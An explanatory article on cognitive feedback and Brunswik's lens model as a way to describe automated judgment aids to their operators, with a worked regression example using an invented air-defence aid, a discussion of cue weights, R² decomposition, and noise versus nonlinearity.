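# Cognitive feedback about automated judgment aids: explaining a machine's judgments with cue weights and fit statistics

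## What is cognitive feedback, and what does it mean to give it about a machine?

Cognitive feedback is information about how a set of judgments relates to the evidence behind it and to the true facts. Psychologists developed it in the 1960s to help people see how they weigh evidence. In the early 2000s, two industrial engineers, Younho Seong and Ann Bisantz, used it to explain an automated system to the person who has to decide whether to accept its judgments.

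Suppose an officer on a warship must judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. Sensors supply its speed, altitude and distance. A computer takes in the same readings and estimates the chance that the aircraft is hostile, say 70 per cent. The officer sees both the readings and the estimate, and may follow the estimate or overrule it. Seong and Bisantz described this arrangement in general terms in the Brunswik Society's newsletter for 2002. The machine receives the same information as the human and combines it into something easier to grasp, such as a probability of attack, which the human then accepts or rejects. Seong and Bisantz (2008) point out in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* that medicine and aviation have similar systems.

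The computer in this example is a judgment aid, or aid, a system that combines several inputs into one estimate or recommendation for a person who makes the final judgment. That person, the operator, remains responsible for the judgment. Each reading is a cue, a piece of information on which a judgment rests. The criterion is the true state of affairs that the judgment estimates, here whether the aircraft is hostile. At the moment of judgment, the operator and the aid have access only to the cues, not to the criterion.

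### The lens model

This vocabulary comes from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik (1903–1955) developed to study how people perceive things like size and distance from imperfect signs. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, traces the original idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, who drew it in his private notebooks; Brunswik added the experiments and the measurement.

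The model is easiest to follow as a diagram, with the cues in a column down the middle, the criterion on the left and the judgment on the right. Lines fan out from the criterion to the cues, then converge on the judgment, as light does through a lens. Each line on the left represents how strongly a cue is related to the criterion. If hostile aircraft tend to fly fast, for example, speed has some validity as a sign of hostility. Each line on the right represents how strongly the judgment is related to a cue, such as how much this judge relies on speed. An arc over the top joins the criterion and the judgment and represents achievement, the correlation between the two over many cases.

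Both sides of the drawing contain uncertainty. On the left, one cause can produce different signs and different causes can produce the same sign, so a fast, low aircraft may be an attacker or an airliner in trouble. On the right, people often give different judgments when they see identical cues twice. The cues also tend to be correlated. Fast aircraft, for example, often fly high. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes what researchers call false agreement, in which two judges reach similar answers by different policies because the cues they rely on rise and fall together. An operator and an aid can agree in this way for months, then disagree about the first aircraft that is fast but low.

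Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, extended the model from perception to judgment in 1955. Twenty years later, he and his colleagues used it as the basis for social judgment theory, which describes the judge and the task in parallel terms. Hammond's first subjects were clinical psychologists who estimated patients' intelligence from their responses to inkblots. He proposed to regard the clinician as "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model". This was a strange way to view a clinician at the time, but it is a natural way to view a computer, which partly explains why the method could later be applied to machines.

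A researcher uses this approach to recover a judgment policy: which cues a judge uses, how heavily each one counts, whether the judgment rises steadily with a cue or in some more complicated way, and what rule combines the cues. The researcher can learn almost none of this from a single judgment, so many are needed. In one study from Dhami and Mumpower's review, Dhami and Ayton sent 81 British judges 41 invented bail cases. The cases differed on nine cues, including the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's ties to the community. Seven cases were duplicates, so the researchers could check whether a judge decided the same case the same way twice.

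The analysis usually uses multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the judgments. The weight of a cue is how much the judgment changes, on average, when that cue changes and the others stay fixed. Using regression does not require believing that the judge carries one out. Dhami and Mumpower quote Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish researcher in the same tradition, who called this belief a common misunderstanding of the theory. Hammond himself later regretted having put so much emphasis on regression as a model of how people organise information. A regression equation describes how judgments relate to cues, and quite different processes can produce the same equation.

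### Outcome feedback and cognitive feedback

The most obvious way to improve someone's judgment is to tell them how each case turned out, which psychologists call outcome feedback. *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback* (Durbin, 1991), a master's thesis that follows earlier work by Michael Doherty and William Balzer, defines it as giving people the correct value immediately after they respond. For example, an officer calls an aircraft hostile and then learns that it was an airliner.

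She can't easily tell what to conclude from that. Because the cues are fallible, she will sometimes be wrong even when she weighs them sensibly, and sometimes be right when she weighs them poorly. On the second problem, Durbin quotes Brehmer's point that success shows a person that a hypothesis works, but it may work for a very different reason from the one the person has in mind. To learn from outcomes alone that she gives altitude too much weight, the officer would have to remember a long series of cases, with all their readings, and in effect do the regression in her head.

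Cognitive feedback shows people statistically how cues relate to their judgments and to the criterion they are trying to judge. Todd and Hammond introduced the procedure in 1965. Their participants made judgments in eight blocks of 25 and received statistics for each block showing how strongly each cue was related to the criterion, how strongly each cue was related to their own judgments, and how closely their judgments tracked the criterion overall. They could see where the first two sets of figures differed.

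Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor named these components in a 1989 review, and Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues restated the division in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (1992).

Task information describes the relation between the cues and the criterion. In Durbin's experiment, for example, participants rated job applicants using three scores (relevant experience, an ability test and an interviewer's rating) and tried to reproduce the ratings of a selection committee. The software could show them a bar divided into segments, one for each score, with the length of each segment representing the weight the committee gave that score. The criterion in this case was itself a judgment, which is common where no better standard exists.

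Cognitive information concerns the relation between the cues and the person's own judgments. Durbin's participants could display a second bar showing the weights implicit in their own ratings. They could also see the ratings they would have given if they had followed their own rule exactly, and so find the applicants for whom they had departed from it.

Functional validity information describes how the judgments relate to the criterion. The simplest example is achievement. Another is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the linear model of the judge and those of the linear model of the criterion. The lens model equation, which Hammond and his colleagues published in 1964, relates achievement to matching.

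The components give participants different information. A participant who learns only that the interview accounts for most of her ratings cannot tell whether that is too much, because cognitive information contains no standard. Achievement supplies a standard, but a low figure does not show what went wrong. The terms are also easy to confuse. "Cognitive information" is only one part of cognitive feedback, and task information does not describe anyone's cognition. Some researchers use "cognitive feedback" more narrowly. *Cognitive Feedback in GDSS* (Sengupta and Te'eni, 1993), a study of software for group decisions, defines it as information about the decision maker's strategy and how accurately he or she applies it, which leaves out the task. When an experiment finds that cognitive feedback helped, it is worth checking which of these kinds of information the participants saw.

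### From one's own policy to the aid's

Cognitive feedback was first used to describe people's own judgments to them. People could benefit from this because they are often poor at stating the weights they give to different cues, although Dhami and Mumpower note that they do better when they only have to pick their own policy out of a set.

Hammond's group soon began to describe people to one another as well. They were interested in disagreements between people who want the same result but weigh the evidence differently. In the early 1970s, Hammond and Brehmer built a computer program, later named POLICY, that let the parties to such a dispute display their policies, compare them and try out changes. Sengupta and Te'eni did something similar with groups of three working at networked computers. The idea of showing one judge how another combines the cues was some thirty years old when Seong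 and Bisantz applied it with a machine as the other judge.

Two people who compare policies can each change theirs, but an aid of the kind described here stays as it is, so the operator has to do all the adjusting. She also has the aid's estimate for the aircraft on her screen, so she has to decide how to use that particular number as well as understand the aid's general approach.

Seong and Bisantz found that the existing versions of the lens model did not quite fit an operator working with an automated aid. In one version, several judges look at the same cues. In another, the judgments made at one stage become cues for the next. Both apply to the operator, because she sees the raw readings and also an estimate the aid computed from them. They therefore combined the two versions into what they called a hybrid lens model.

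The hybrid layout makes it easier to see how an operator could mistake the aid's estimate for independent evidence. The estimate contains no observation that her own display lacks. If the aircraft's speed worries her, and the aid's high estimate then worries her more, she may have counted the speed twice. The estimate can still be useful because the aid may combine the readings better than she does, but she cannot tell from the number whether it does.

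*Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), a book chapter first printed in 2006, uses the term meta-information for the lens-model description of the aid that the operator receives, and calls its use "feedforward". Feedforward is the more accurate term, because feedback, in Durbin's definition, returns some measure of a system's output to the system that produced it, and here nothing returns to the aid. The description goes to the operator, who has it when she makes her own judgments. The term was already in use in decision-making research, where Krotow (1992) lists feedforward as a separate category alongside cognitive and outcome feedback.

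When the judge being described is an automated aid, cognitive information describes how heavily the aid weights each input and how well a weighted sum of the inputs reproduces its estimates. Functional validity information describes how closely those estimates have matched the truth. Task information stays the same because it describes aircraft and their behaviour, which do not depend on the judge. The word "cognitive" is figurative here, since an aid has a policy only in the sense that its outputs depend on its inputs in a regular way.

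An operator wants this information so that she can tell how the aid combines its inputs and how far she can rely on the result. The first question is a version of "What is it doing?", which Kirlik, in *Cognitive Engineering*, the opening chapter of the same book, counts among the basic puzzles of anyone who uses technology. The second question is about trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, observe that people often fail to rely on automation appropriately, and that trust guides their reliance when the system is too complex to understand fully. Trust is well calibrated when it rises and falls with the quality of the aid.

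An aid's past accuracy and the way it weighs the cues are separate facts, and the officer cannot work out either one from the other. Suppose she knows that the aid has been right about most aircraft, but that the altitude sensor has been giving odd readings since the morning. The aid's record is of little use to her now, because it comes from days when the sensor worked. If she also knows that the aid's estimates depend mostly on altitude, she has a reason to discount today's estimates, whereas if altitude hardly counts, she can go on using them. An aid may also weigh the cues in a way that she finds reasonable and still have a poor record, because hostile aircraft do not behave as she and its designers expect.

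### Why describe the aid from outside?

Some aids don't need an outside description. If the aid is a published formula that adds up three readings with fixed weights, the operator can read the weights off the formula. There is reason to give an outside description only when the operator can't do this or when doing it wouldn't help.

A manufacturer may keep the aid's code secret, or a military may classify it. Regression works without the code, using a record of inputs and outputs that a buyer can often collect by running the aid on a set of cases.

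Even when the code is open, it may be too complicated to help. Schaffer, in *A Quantitative Investigation into the Design Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems*, writes that systems built on complex algorithms are often effective but opaque, while simple tools are transparent and predictable but limited. An officer with a minute to decide cannot work through thousands of lines of code, even if every line is correct and well documented.

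Aids that learn their behaviour from data raise a further difficulty, because nobody wrote down the rule they follow. Conventional software contains a rule that somebody wrote, but a learned model may contain only a general procedure and a very large table of fitted numbers, with no line that corresponds to "speed counts for more than altitude". *Will We Trust What We Don’t Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) describes a lack of interpretability as inherent in many modern AI techniques. Even the people who built such an aid may have to study its outputs to find out how it treats a given cue, much as Hammond did with his clinicians.

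The lens model suits this position because it doesn't require access to the judge's internal workings. Bisantz and Pritchett (2003), in *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, had already used one set of lens-model measures to compare human judgments about aircraft collisions with those of automated systems. Their analysis was for designers and trainers, whereas Seong and Bisantz gave this kind of description to the operator.

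An outside description depends on good records. Whoever prepares it must know which inputs the aid receives, and secrecy can hide these along with the code. If the aid also uses an aircraft's heading and nobody recorded it, the regression will attribute some of the heading's influence to recorded cues that correlate with it, and the operator will get misleading weights. Measuring the aid's accuracy also requires cases in which somebody eventually established what the aircraft was. Real attacks are rare, so for an air-defence aid many of these cases would probably have to come from exercises and simulations, and the accuracy figures would apply to real aircraft only to the extent that the simulated ones resembled them.

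## How are an aid's cue weights and fit computed and shown?

To describe an aid from outside, an analyst runs it on a set of cases, fits a regression equation to its outputs and shows the equation to the operator as a picture. Software does the fitting quickly, so most of the work is choosing the cases and deciding which numbers to show. Either choice can change how important a cue appears.

### From cases to an equation

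The analyst first lists the cues, which the aid's specification should state, and then decides what form each one takes in the equation. In *A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis*, Yoon, He and Bolton reanalysed an experiment in which engineering students judged how likely two aircraft were to pass too close to each other. Their regression replaced the speeds and headings with two cues computed from the flight paths, the expected miss distance and a measure of how noisy the position data were, because these could sensibly be added together. They think finding such cues can be the hardest part of the method. A computed cue often improves the fit, but it helps an operator only if she can see or estimate the same quantity on her own display.

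He then chooses the cases, either by sampling real operation or by designing combinations of cue values. McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, explains why a real sample is inefficient. The effect of a cue shows up best at the ends of its range, where a steep line and a flat one are far apart, but most real cases sit near the middle. To find out which of two cues counts for more, the analyst needs cases in which they point in opposite directions, and these are scarce when the cues usually go together. (Extreme values alone can't reveal a curve, so the set needs some middle values as well.)

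Some designed cases could never occur. McClelland's example is a university applicant with a perfect entrance-test score and a grade average of zero. Human experts who meet such cases dismiss the task as irrelevant. An aid returns a number for any input, but its output for an impossible aircraft may be a poor guide to how it judges real ones. McClelland suggests keeping a designed set within plausible limits, or adding a few plausible extremes to a real sample. An analyst can also fit the equation on designed cases and apply it to real ones to estimate the statistics a representative sample would have given.

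Next the analyst runs every case and records the output, preferably as the number the aid computes before rounding it or converting it into a category. He runs some cases again to check that the outputs are repeatable. An aid with two outputs needs two equations, since a judge can weigh the same cues differently for different questions. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of Irish general practitioners and back pain, half the doctors gave the patient's current pain the most weight when judging severity, and none gave motivation the most weight. When judging the risk of future disability, 39 per cent gave motivation the most weight and 14 per cent gave current pain the most. A software update can also change an aid's weights, so the analyst has to repeat the work after each one.

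The regression equation has the form

Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

where Y is the aid's output, the Xs are the k cues, b₀ is a constant and e is the part of the output that the rest of the equation misses. The program finds the values of b that make the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. Each b is a raw weight, which gives a cue's effect on the output per unit of that cue.

A standardised weight measures the same effect as the raw weight, but in standard deviations. The analyst multiplies the raw weight by the cue's standard deviation and divides by the output's standard deviation. R², which measures the linear fit, is one minus the ratio of the variance of the linear model's prediction errors to the variance of the aid's outputs.

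The R² for the cases used in the fitting is usually too high, because the program chose the weights to suit those cases. The analyst therefore sets some cases aside, predicts the aid's outputs for them and computes the fit again. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, calls predicting new cases the true test of competing models of a judge. Engineers apply the same check when they use standardised weights to explain computer simulations. OpenTURNS's *Uncertainty ranking*, part of the manual for a software library, calls the weights useless if the linear model fits poorly and points users to a tool that checks the model on test data.

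### A worked example

A small invented aid, the example aid, shows the whole calculation. It has three cues, and each takes only the values −1 and +1: speed (x₁, slow or fast), altitude (x₂, high or low) and distance (x₃, far or near). The output is the estimated chance, in per cent, that an aircraft is hostile. The aid computes it by a rule that the analyst cannot see:

Y = 50 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ + 5x₃ + 10x₁x₂

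There are only eight possible inputs, so he runs the aid on all of them. The last two columns of the table show the fitted equation's prediction and how far the aid's output differs from it.

| Speed | Altitude | Distance | Aid's output | Linear summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast (+) | low (+) | near (+) | 95 | 85 | +10 |
| fast (+) | low (+) | far (−) | 85 | 75 | +10 |
| fast (+) | high (−) | near (+) | 55 | 65 | −10 |
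| fast (+) | high (−) | far (−) | 45 | 55 | −10 |
| slow (−) | low (+) | near (+) | 35 | 45 | −10 |
| slow (−) | low (+) | far (−) | 25 | 35 | −10 |
| slow (−) | high (−) | near (+) | 35 | 25 | +10 |
| slow (−) | high (−) | far (−) | 25 | 15 | +10 |

The outputs have a mean of 50 and a variance of 625, so their standard deviation is 25.

The weight of speed can be calculated by hand. The four fast aircraft have outputs of 95, 85, 55 and 45, which average 70. The four slow ones have outputs of 35, 25, 35 and 25, which average 30. Going from slow to fast therefore raises the output by 40 points on average. That step covers two units, from −1 to +1, so the raw weight is 20. StatsRef's *Full factorial designs* describes an equivalent way to get the 40 points, by subtracting the sum of the low runs from the sum of the high runs and dividing by four. Comparing averages works because the fast and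 slow groups contain the same mix of altitudes and distances. The same calculation gives weights of 10 for altitude and 5 for distance.

Each cue has a standard deviation of 1, so the standardised weights are 20/25, 10/25 and 5/25, or 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The linear summary is 50 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ + 5x₃. It misses every output by 10 points because it omits the x₁x₂ term. The error variance is therefore 100, and R² is 1 − 100/625 = 0.84.

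Here the analyst has no new cases left to predict. If he had fitted the equation to only seven of the combinations and used it to predict the eighth, he would have missed by 20 points, whichever one he left out. Errors on new cases can be much larger than errors on the cases used to fit the equation, especially when there are few cases for each weight.

### Units and ranges

Raw weights depend on the units of the cues. If the analyst had coded the cues 0 and 1, the weights would have been 40, 20 and 10, with the same R². Rocke (2026), in *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, recommends −1 and +1 for most purposes, partly because this coding is centred on the middle of the design. Physical units can be more misleading. If slow and fast mean 200 and 600 knots, and high and low mean 35,000 and 5,000 feet, the weight of speed is 0.1 points per knot and that of altitude is about 0.0007 points per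 foot. An operator who saw these weights might conclude that altitude hardly matters, even though it has half the effect of speed over the range tested.

Standardised weights have no units, but they depend on how much each cue varies in the chosen cases. Suppose the analyst takes cases from a log in which 90% of aircraft are fast, while altitude and distance are still evenly split and unrelated to speed. The standardised weights are now about 0.52 for speed and 0.78 for altitude, so altitude looks more important even though the aid has not changed.

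This is partly because speed varies less in this log, so it accounts for less of the variation in the outputs. The raw weight of altitude has also risen, from 10 to 18, because altitude affects this aid's estimates only when the aircraft is fast, and most aircraft in the log are fast. Raw weights shift like this only when the aid's rule is not a weighted sum. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) illustrates this by showing that the best linear approximation to a curve, unlike that to a straight line, depends on where the cases fall.

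A weight therefore needs a description of the cases used to compute it. A designed set counts every value of a cue equally, whereas a log counts common situations more heavily. If the operator's traffic is nearly all fast, the 18 describes her situation better than the 10.

### Correlated cues

When two cues nearly always move together, regression has little evidence for separating their effects. The standard error of a weight, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of cases to the next, shows how costly this is:

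SE(bⱼ) = (s_Y / sⱼ) × √[(1 − R²) / ((1 − Rⱼ²)(m − k − 1))]

Here s_Y and sⱼ are the standard deviations of the output and the cue, m is the number of cases, k is the number of cues, and Rⱼ² measures how well the other cues predict cue j. If speed and altitude correlate at 0.9 and distance is unrelated to both, Rⱼ² for speed is 0.81. The standard error of speed's weight is then 2.3 times what it would be with uncorrelated cues, and the analyst needs about five times as many cases for the same precision. Speed may get a large weight and altitude a small one in one sample, and the reverse in the next, even though both equations predict the aid's outputs about equally well.

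Someone who studies human judges on real cases has to accept the correlation between speed and altitude. An analyst studying an aid can avoid it by running the aid on cases in which he sets speed and altitude independently, unless all he has is a log.

Correlation between cues also changes some measures of importance, even with many cases. Suppose the log comes from a training range where fast aircraft usually fly low and slow ones high, so that the two cues agree nine times in ten (a correlation of 0.8). All three cues are still evenly split, and distance is unrelated to the others. The next table compares the results for the example aid, with measures that divide R² among the cues in the last two rows.

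| Measure | Designed set: speed, altitude, distance | Range log: speed, altitude, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 20, 10, 5 | 20, 10, 5 |
| Standardised weight | 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.67, 0.34, 0.17 |
| Correlation with output | 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.94, 0.88, 0.17 |
| LMG share of R² | 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.53, 0.40, 0.03 |
| PMVD share of R² | 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.74, 0.19, 0.03 |

Only the raw weights stay the same. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) reports a similar pattern in 14 people who made judgments under three patterns of correlation between the cues. Their standardised weights and simple correlations changed significantly, but their raw weights did not. A lack of significant change in 14 people is weak evidence by itself, but it is what the arithmetic predicts for judges who roughly add up their cues. The log of mostly fast aircraft shows that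 the result does not extend to every rule.

The simple correlations change most. Altitude's correlation rises from half of speed's to nearly the same value, because low aircraft on the range are mostly fast and altitude's correlation therefore includes some of the effect of speed. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, derives its weights from correlations of this kind and presents them as each cue's independent contribution. That interpretation is hard to accept because the cues in the study were highly correlated.

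### Dividing R² among the cues

People often want to know how much of an aid's behaviour is due to each cue. When the cues are uncorrelated, each cue's share is its squared standardised weight. For the example aid, these shares are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to the R² of 0.84. On the training range, where speed and altitude are correlated, the squared weights add up to only 0.60, while R² is 0.96. The remaining 0.36 comes from speed and altitude moving together, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

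*Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) reviews several ways to divide R² among the cues. LMG, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, adds the cues to the equation one at a time, measures how much each raises R², and averages the results over every possible order. On the range, speed raises R² by 0.89 if it enters before altitude and by 0.16 if it enters after, which averages to about 0.53. PMVD also averages over the orders, but weights them so that a cue whose regression weight is zero gets no share.

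Both methods become slow with many cues, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. In *Variance-based importance measures for high-dimensional linear model via Johnson indices*, Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon (2025) could not compute either for all the inputs in a set of house-price data. They used Johnson's faster approximation to LMG to help narrow 34 numerical inputs down to ten, then computed all the measures for those ten. For smaller problems, the software that Groemping describes in *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R* computes both LMG and PMVD.

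The methods give different results for a cue that the equation doesn't use. Suppose an aid's output depended on speed alone. On the training range, LMG would still give altitude 32 per cent of the credit, because altitude predicts the output quite well when speed is left out. Grömping defends this result for cases where nobody knows the causal structure, since a variable with a weight of zero may still matter by acting through another. That defence doesn't apply when an analyst can change the altitude reading, keep the others fixed and watch the output. An officer with a faulty altitude sensor needs to know that altitude has no effect on this aid's output, and the 32 per cent would mislead her.

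Shares of R² can still be useful to a designer who wants to know which readings account for the variation in an aid's estimates on ordinary days. Grömping considers them suitable for a crude assessment but finds no convincing theory behind any of them. Raw weights over a stated range are more practical for the operator because they show how far the estimate would move if one reading were different.

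### How many cases, and how certain are the weights?

The usual advice on how many cases to use comes from work with people. Beckstead cites Thomas Stewart's minimum of 50 cases for four to ten uncorrelated cues, and Ray Cooksey's suggestion that 80 or 90 may be closer to the best number. In practice, studies use similar numbers. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) found an average of 88 judgments per person across 259 experimental settings. These figures partly reflect human patience, since most people can make only 40 to 75 judgments an hour. An aid can process thousands of cases overnight, so an analyst with access to it has little reason to stop at 90 and is more likely to run short of realistic cases.

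Confidence intervals need care when the judge is a machine. In the example, the standard-error formula gives 5 for every weight. With so few cases, a 95 per cent interval extends about 14 points either side of the weight, so speed's runs from 6 to 34, altitude's from −4 to 24 and distance's from −9 to 19. But the analyst has run every possible input, so he knows the weights for that set exactly. The formula treats the 10-point misses as random noise that would differ next time, but this aid would produce the same misses again. If he adds every product of the cues to the equation, it has eight coefficients for eight cases and no misses, so the standard errors can't be computed. Rocke's lecture shows a similar eight-run experiment in which the program prints "NaN" ("not a number") in place of each standard error.

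An interval makes sense when the cases are a sample from some larger set, such as a year's traffic. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) point out in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that even then the ordinary formula can make the interval too wide or too narrow. If the aid's rule is nonlinear, its weights vary from sample to sample even when the rule has no randomness, because each sample contains different cases. They recommend either the sandwich estimator, which is a corrected formula, or the bootstrap. For the bootstrap, the analyst draws a new set of the same size from the original cases, allowing repeats, and refits the equation. He does this about a thousand times to see how widely the weights vary.

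Many researchers have instead used significance tests to decide which cues a judge uses. Beckstead objects that a test can miss a real effect when there are too few cases. One of his examples is a study in which seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. The tests indicated that the experts used about ten cues on average when each made 128 judgments from designed descriptions, but only about one when each made 16 from photographs. Yet many cues were more strongly related to the ratings of the photographs than to those of the descriptions. For the example aid, the usual 5 per cent test would keep speed and discard altitude and distance, though both are in the rule.

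### Aids that answer yes or no

Some aids report only "hostile" or "not hostile". If the analyst codes these answers 1 and 0 and fits a straight line, it can predict values below 0 or above 1. He would usually turn to logistic regression:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁X₁ + … + bₖXₖ

Here p is the probability that the aid classifies an aircraft as hostile. A weight is now the change in the log odds of that classification per unit of the cue, so with a weight of 0.7, each additional unit roughly doubles the odds. Few operators will find this easy to read, so it is clearer to show them how often the aid classifies slow and fast aircraft as hostile when the other cues are held constant.

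Logistic regression can also fail on an aid that always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose the example aid answers "hostile" whenever its estimate reaches 50, which happens for three of the eight combinations, all of them fast aircraft. A weighted sum of the cues can separate these three perfectly from the other five, so the equation has no finite solution, because larger weights always fit better. Depending on the program, the analyst gets a warning or huge, meaningless weights. The analyst can use a version that penalises large weights, but if the aid's estimate before the cut-off is available, ordinary regression on that estimate is simpler and more informative.

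When Beckstead uses logistic regression, he repeats statisticians' advice to prefer a likelihood-ratio test of a weight to the common Wald test, which can behave erratically. R² has no single equivalent for yes-or-no outputs, so the display needs a label for its measure of fit. The share of the aid's held-out answers that the equation predicts correctly is easy to explain, provided the operator also sees how often the aid gives its more common answer.

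### What the operator sees

Weights can be shown as bars, but the analyst has to decide how to scale them. One option is to make the weights add up to 1. In a study that Jim Holzworth reported to the Brunswik Society (1995), baseball fans judged whether they would support games played during a labour dispute. The relative weights were 0.64 for the percentage of replacement players, 0.19 for ticket discounts and 0.17 for pickets outside the ground. Such weights are easy to compare, but they don't show how far each cue moves the judgment or how well the equation describes the judge.

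A small weight is better shown as a short bar with its margin of error than left off the operator's screen. A missing bar would suggest that the aid ignores the cue, when the analyst may only have had too few cases. Beckstead describes studies in which participants tried to pick out their own policy from a set. In two of them, the researchers had replaced every non-significant weight with a zero, and most participants used the pattern of zeros to find theirs. That pattern depended partly on how well each judge's equation fit. With 160 cases and 19 cues, a weight, measured as a share of variance, had to reach 0.008 to be shown as non-zero if the judge's equation had an R² of 0.90, but 0.039 if the R² was 0.50.

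A display can show more than weights and fit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an aid that recommends which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. The simpler display showed how much importance the aid gave to each of the vehicle's capabilities, and the fuller one also showed how the aid made its calculations. In *The Effect of Information Analysis Automation Display Content on Human Judgment Performance*, Bass, Baumgart and Shepley (2013) tested adding the aid's strategy, the variability of the sensor data, or both to an aircraft-conflict display. Noise in the data is worth considering for any aid, because regression weights don't show how trustworthy a reading is.

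For the example aid, a display could look like this:

```
HOW THIS AID USES ITS READINGS
Average change in its estimate when one reading changes
and the other two stay the same

Speed      slow to fast   ████████████████████   +40 points
Altitude   high to low    ██████████             +20 points
Distance   far to near    █████                  +10 points

Fit: these three effects reproduce 84% of the variance
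in the aid's estimates (all 8 combinations tested).
```

Each bar shows twice the cue's raw weight because it covers the cue's full change from −1 to +1. The bars need no margins of error because the analyst ran the aid on every combination of cue values. For an aid with continuous readings, the labels would give actual values, such as "200 to 600 knots", and the fit would come from held-out cases.

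An operator could easily mistake "84%" for the aid's accuracy, so the display should include a plain explanation: "Speed affects this aid's estimate most, altitude half as much, and distance a quarter as much. Adding the three effects gives a result within 10 points of the aid's estimate, but doesn't show whether that estimate is right."

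## What do the fit statistics say about the aid's reliability?

An operator who calls an aid reliable may mean that its linear summary describes it well, that it gives the same output whenever it receives the same inputs, or that its outputs are right. Linear fit, repeatability and achievement measure these separately, and an aid can do perfectly on two of them and fail on the other. For example, an aid that rates aircraft by distance alone could fit a straight line exactly and give the same outputs on every run. But if hostile aircraft are no nearer than friendly ones, its ratings won't identify the hostile ones.

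### Consistency in people

The 84 per cent on the example aid's display is a linear fit. Psychologists who study human judges treat this figure as a kind of reliability and call its square root, R_s, consistency or cognitive control. As Dhami and Mumpower explain, Hammond and Summers proposed in 1972 that a good judge needs both knowledge of the task and control over how she applies that knowledge. A doctor may know which symptoms matter and still weigh them differently on Friday than on Monday.

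Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, divide the variance of a person's judgments into a part that follows the cues and a residual. They treat R² as a measure of how consistently the person uses the cues and 1 − R² as a measure of inconsistency. They equate the residual with "occasion noise", Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's term in their book *Noise* for variation in one person's judgments of the same case.

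This makes sense for people because their judgments vary. In a 1970 passage quoted in the University of Pennsylvania's *Guessing means*, the psychologist Goldberg wrote that the clinician "lacks the machine's reliability" and blamed boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. In *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time*, 33 undergraduates rated 50 imaginary public utility plants twice, two weeks apart. On average, the ratings predicted by their regression equations agreed better across the two sessions than their actual ratings did. At least some of what the equations missed was therefore temporary variation, since a stable habit would have reappeared in the second session.

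The residual may not all be noise. Doherty and a colleague asked 16 insurance managers to judge job applicants described by 66 cues. On new cases, R_s ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, which Doherty and colleagues describe as low to moderate consistency. But managers who steadily applied a complicated rule could produce the same figures. By 1975, Hammond's group had distinguished "cognitive control", the agreement between a person's judgments and her own best-fitting model, from "consistency", the agreement between repeated judgments of identical cases.

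### The noisy twin

A deterministic aid always returns the same output for the same inputs, so it has no occasion noise. Any variance in its output that the linear summary doesn't explain comes from a nonlinear rule or from inputs that the analyst left out. For the example aid, the unexplained 16 per cent comes entirely from the x₁x₂ term.

Now suppose another manufacturer sells a twin of that aid, with this rule:

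Y = 50 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ + 5x₃ + random noise with a standard deviation of 10

The three cues contribute 400, 100 and 25 to the variance of the outputs, and the noise contributes 100. The total is 625, and the linear part accounts for 525 of it, as in the example aid. Over many runs, an analyst who looked only at weights and fit could not tell the two aids apart.

| Measure, over many runs | Example aid | Noisy twin |
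|---|---|---|
| Raw weights: speed, altitude, distance | 20, 10, 5 | 20, 10, 5 |
| R² | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between two runs on the same inputs | 1 | 0.84 |
| R² after averaging four runs of each input | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Running the same inputs twice distinguishes the two aids. The example aid returns identical numbers, while the twin's two estimates for one aircraft differ by about 11 points on average. Averaging several runs improves the twin's estimates because its errors partly cancel, but it doesn't change the example aid's estimates.

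Many aids will have both kinds of residual. If r is the correlation between two runs on the same inputs, the analyst can divide the missing variance like this:

1 − R² = (1 − r) + (r − R²)

If r is the repeat correlation, 1 − r is the share of variance in the aid's judgments that is noise, and r − R² is the share that recurs on every run but that the linear summary doesn't reproduce. For an aid with an R² of 0.84 and a repeat correlation of 0.94, 6 per cent of the variance is noise and 10 per cent comes from nonlinearity or omitted inputs. The linear summary can't reproduce noise, so R² can't exceed r, apart from sampling error.

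Repeating cases can give a misleading picture of the aid's consistency. A program that draws random numbers may start from the same seed each time, which makes a noisy aid look deterministic. An aid that also uses the time of day or data from the previous aircraft may look noisy because the analyst didn't hold those inputs fixed. He can check for this by repeating the cases in a different order and on a different day. Software with no deliberate randomness can also give slightly different results, because computers round their arithmetic and may add the same numbers in a different order.

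A correlation is less convenient for an aid that answers only yes or no. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, find the share of successes p, and score consistency as (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The same formula measures the consistency of an aid's answers about an aircraft, because the correct answer doesn't change between runs.

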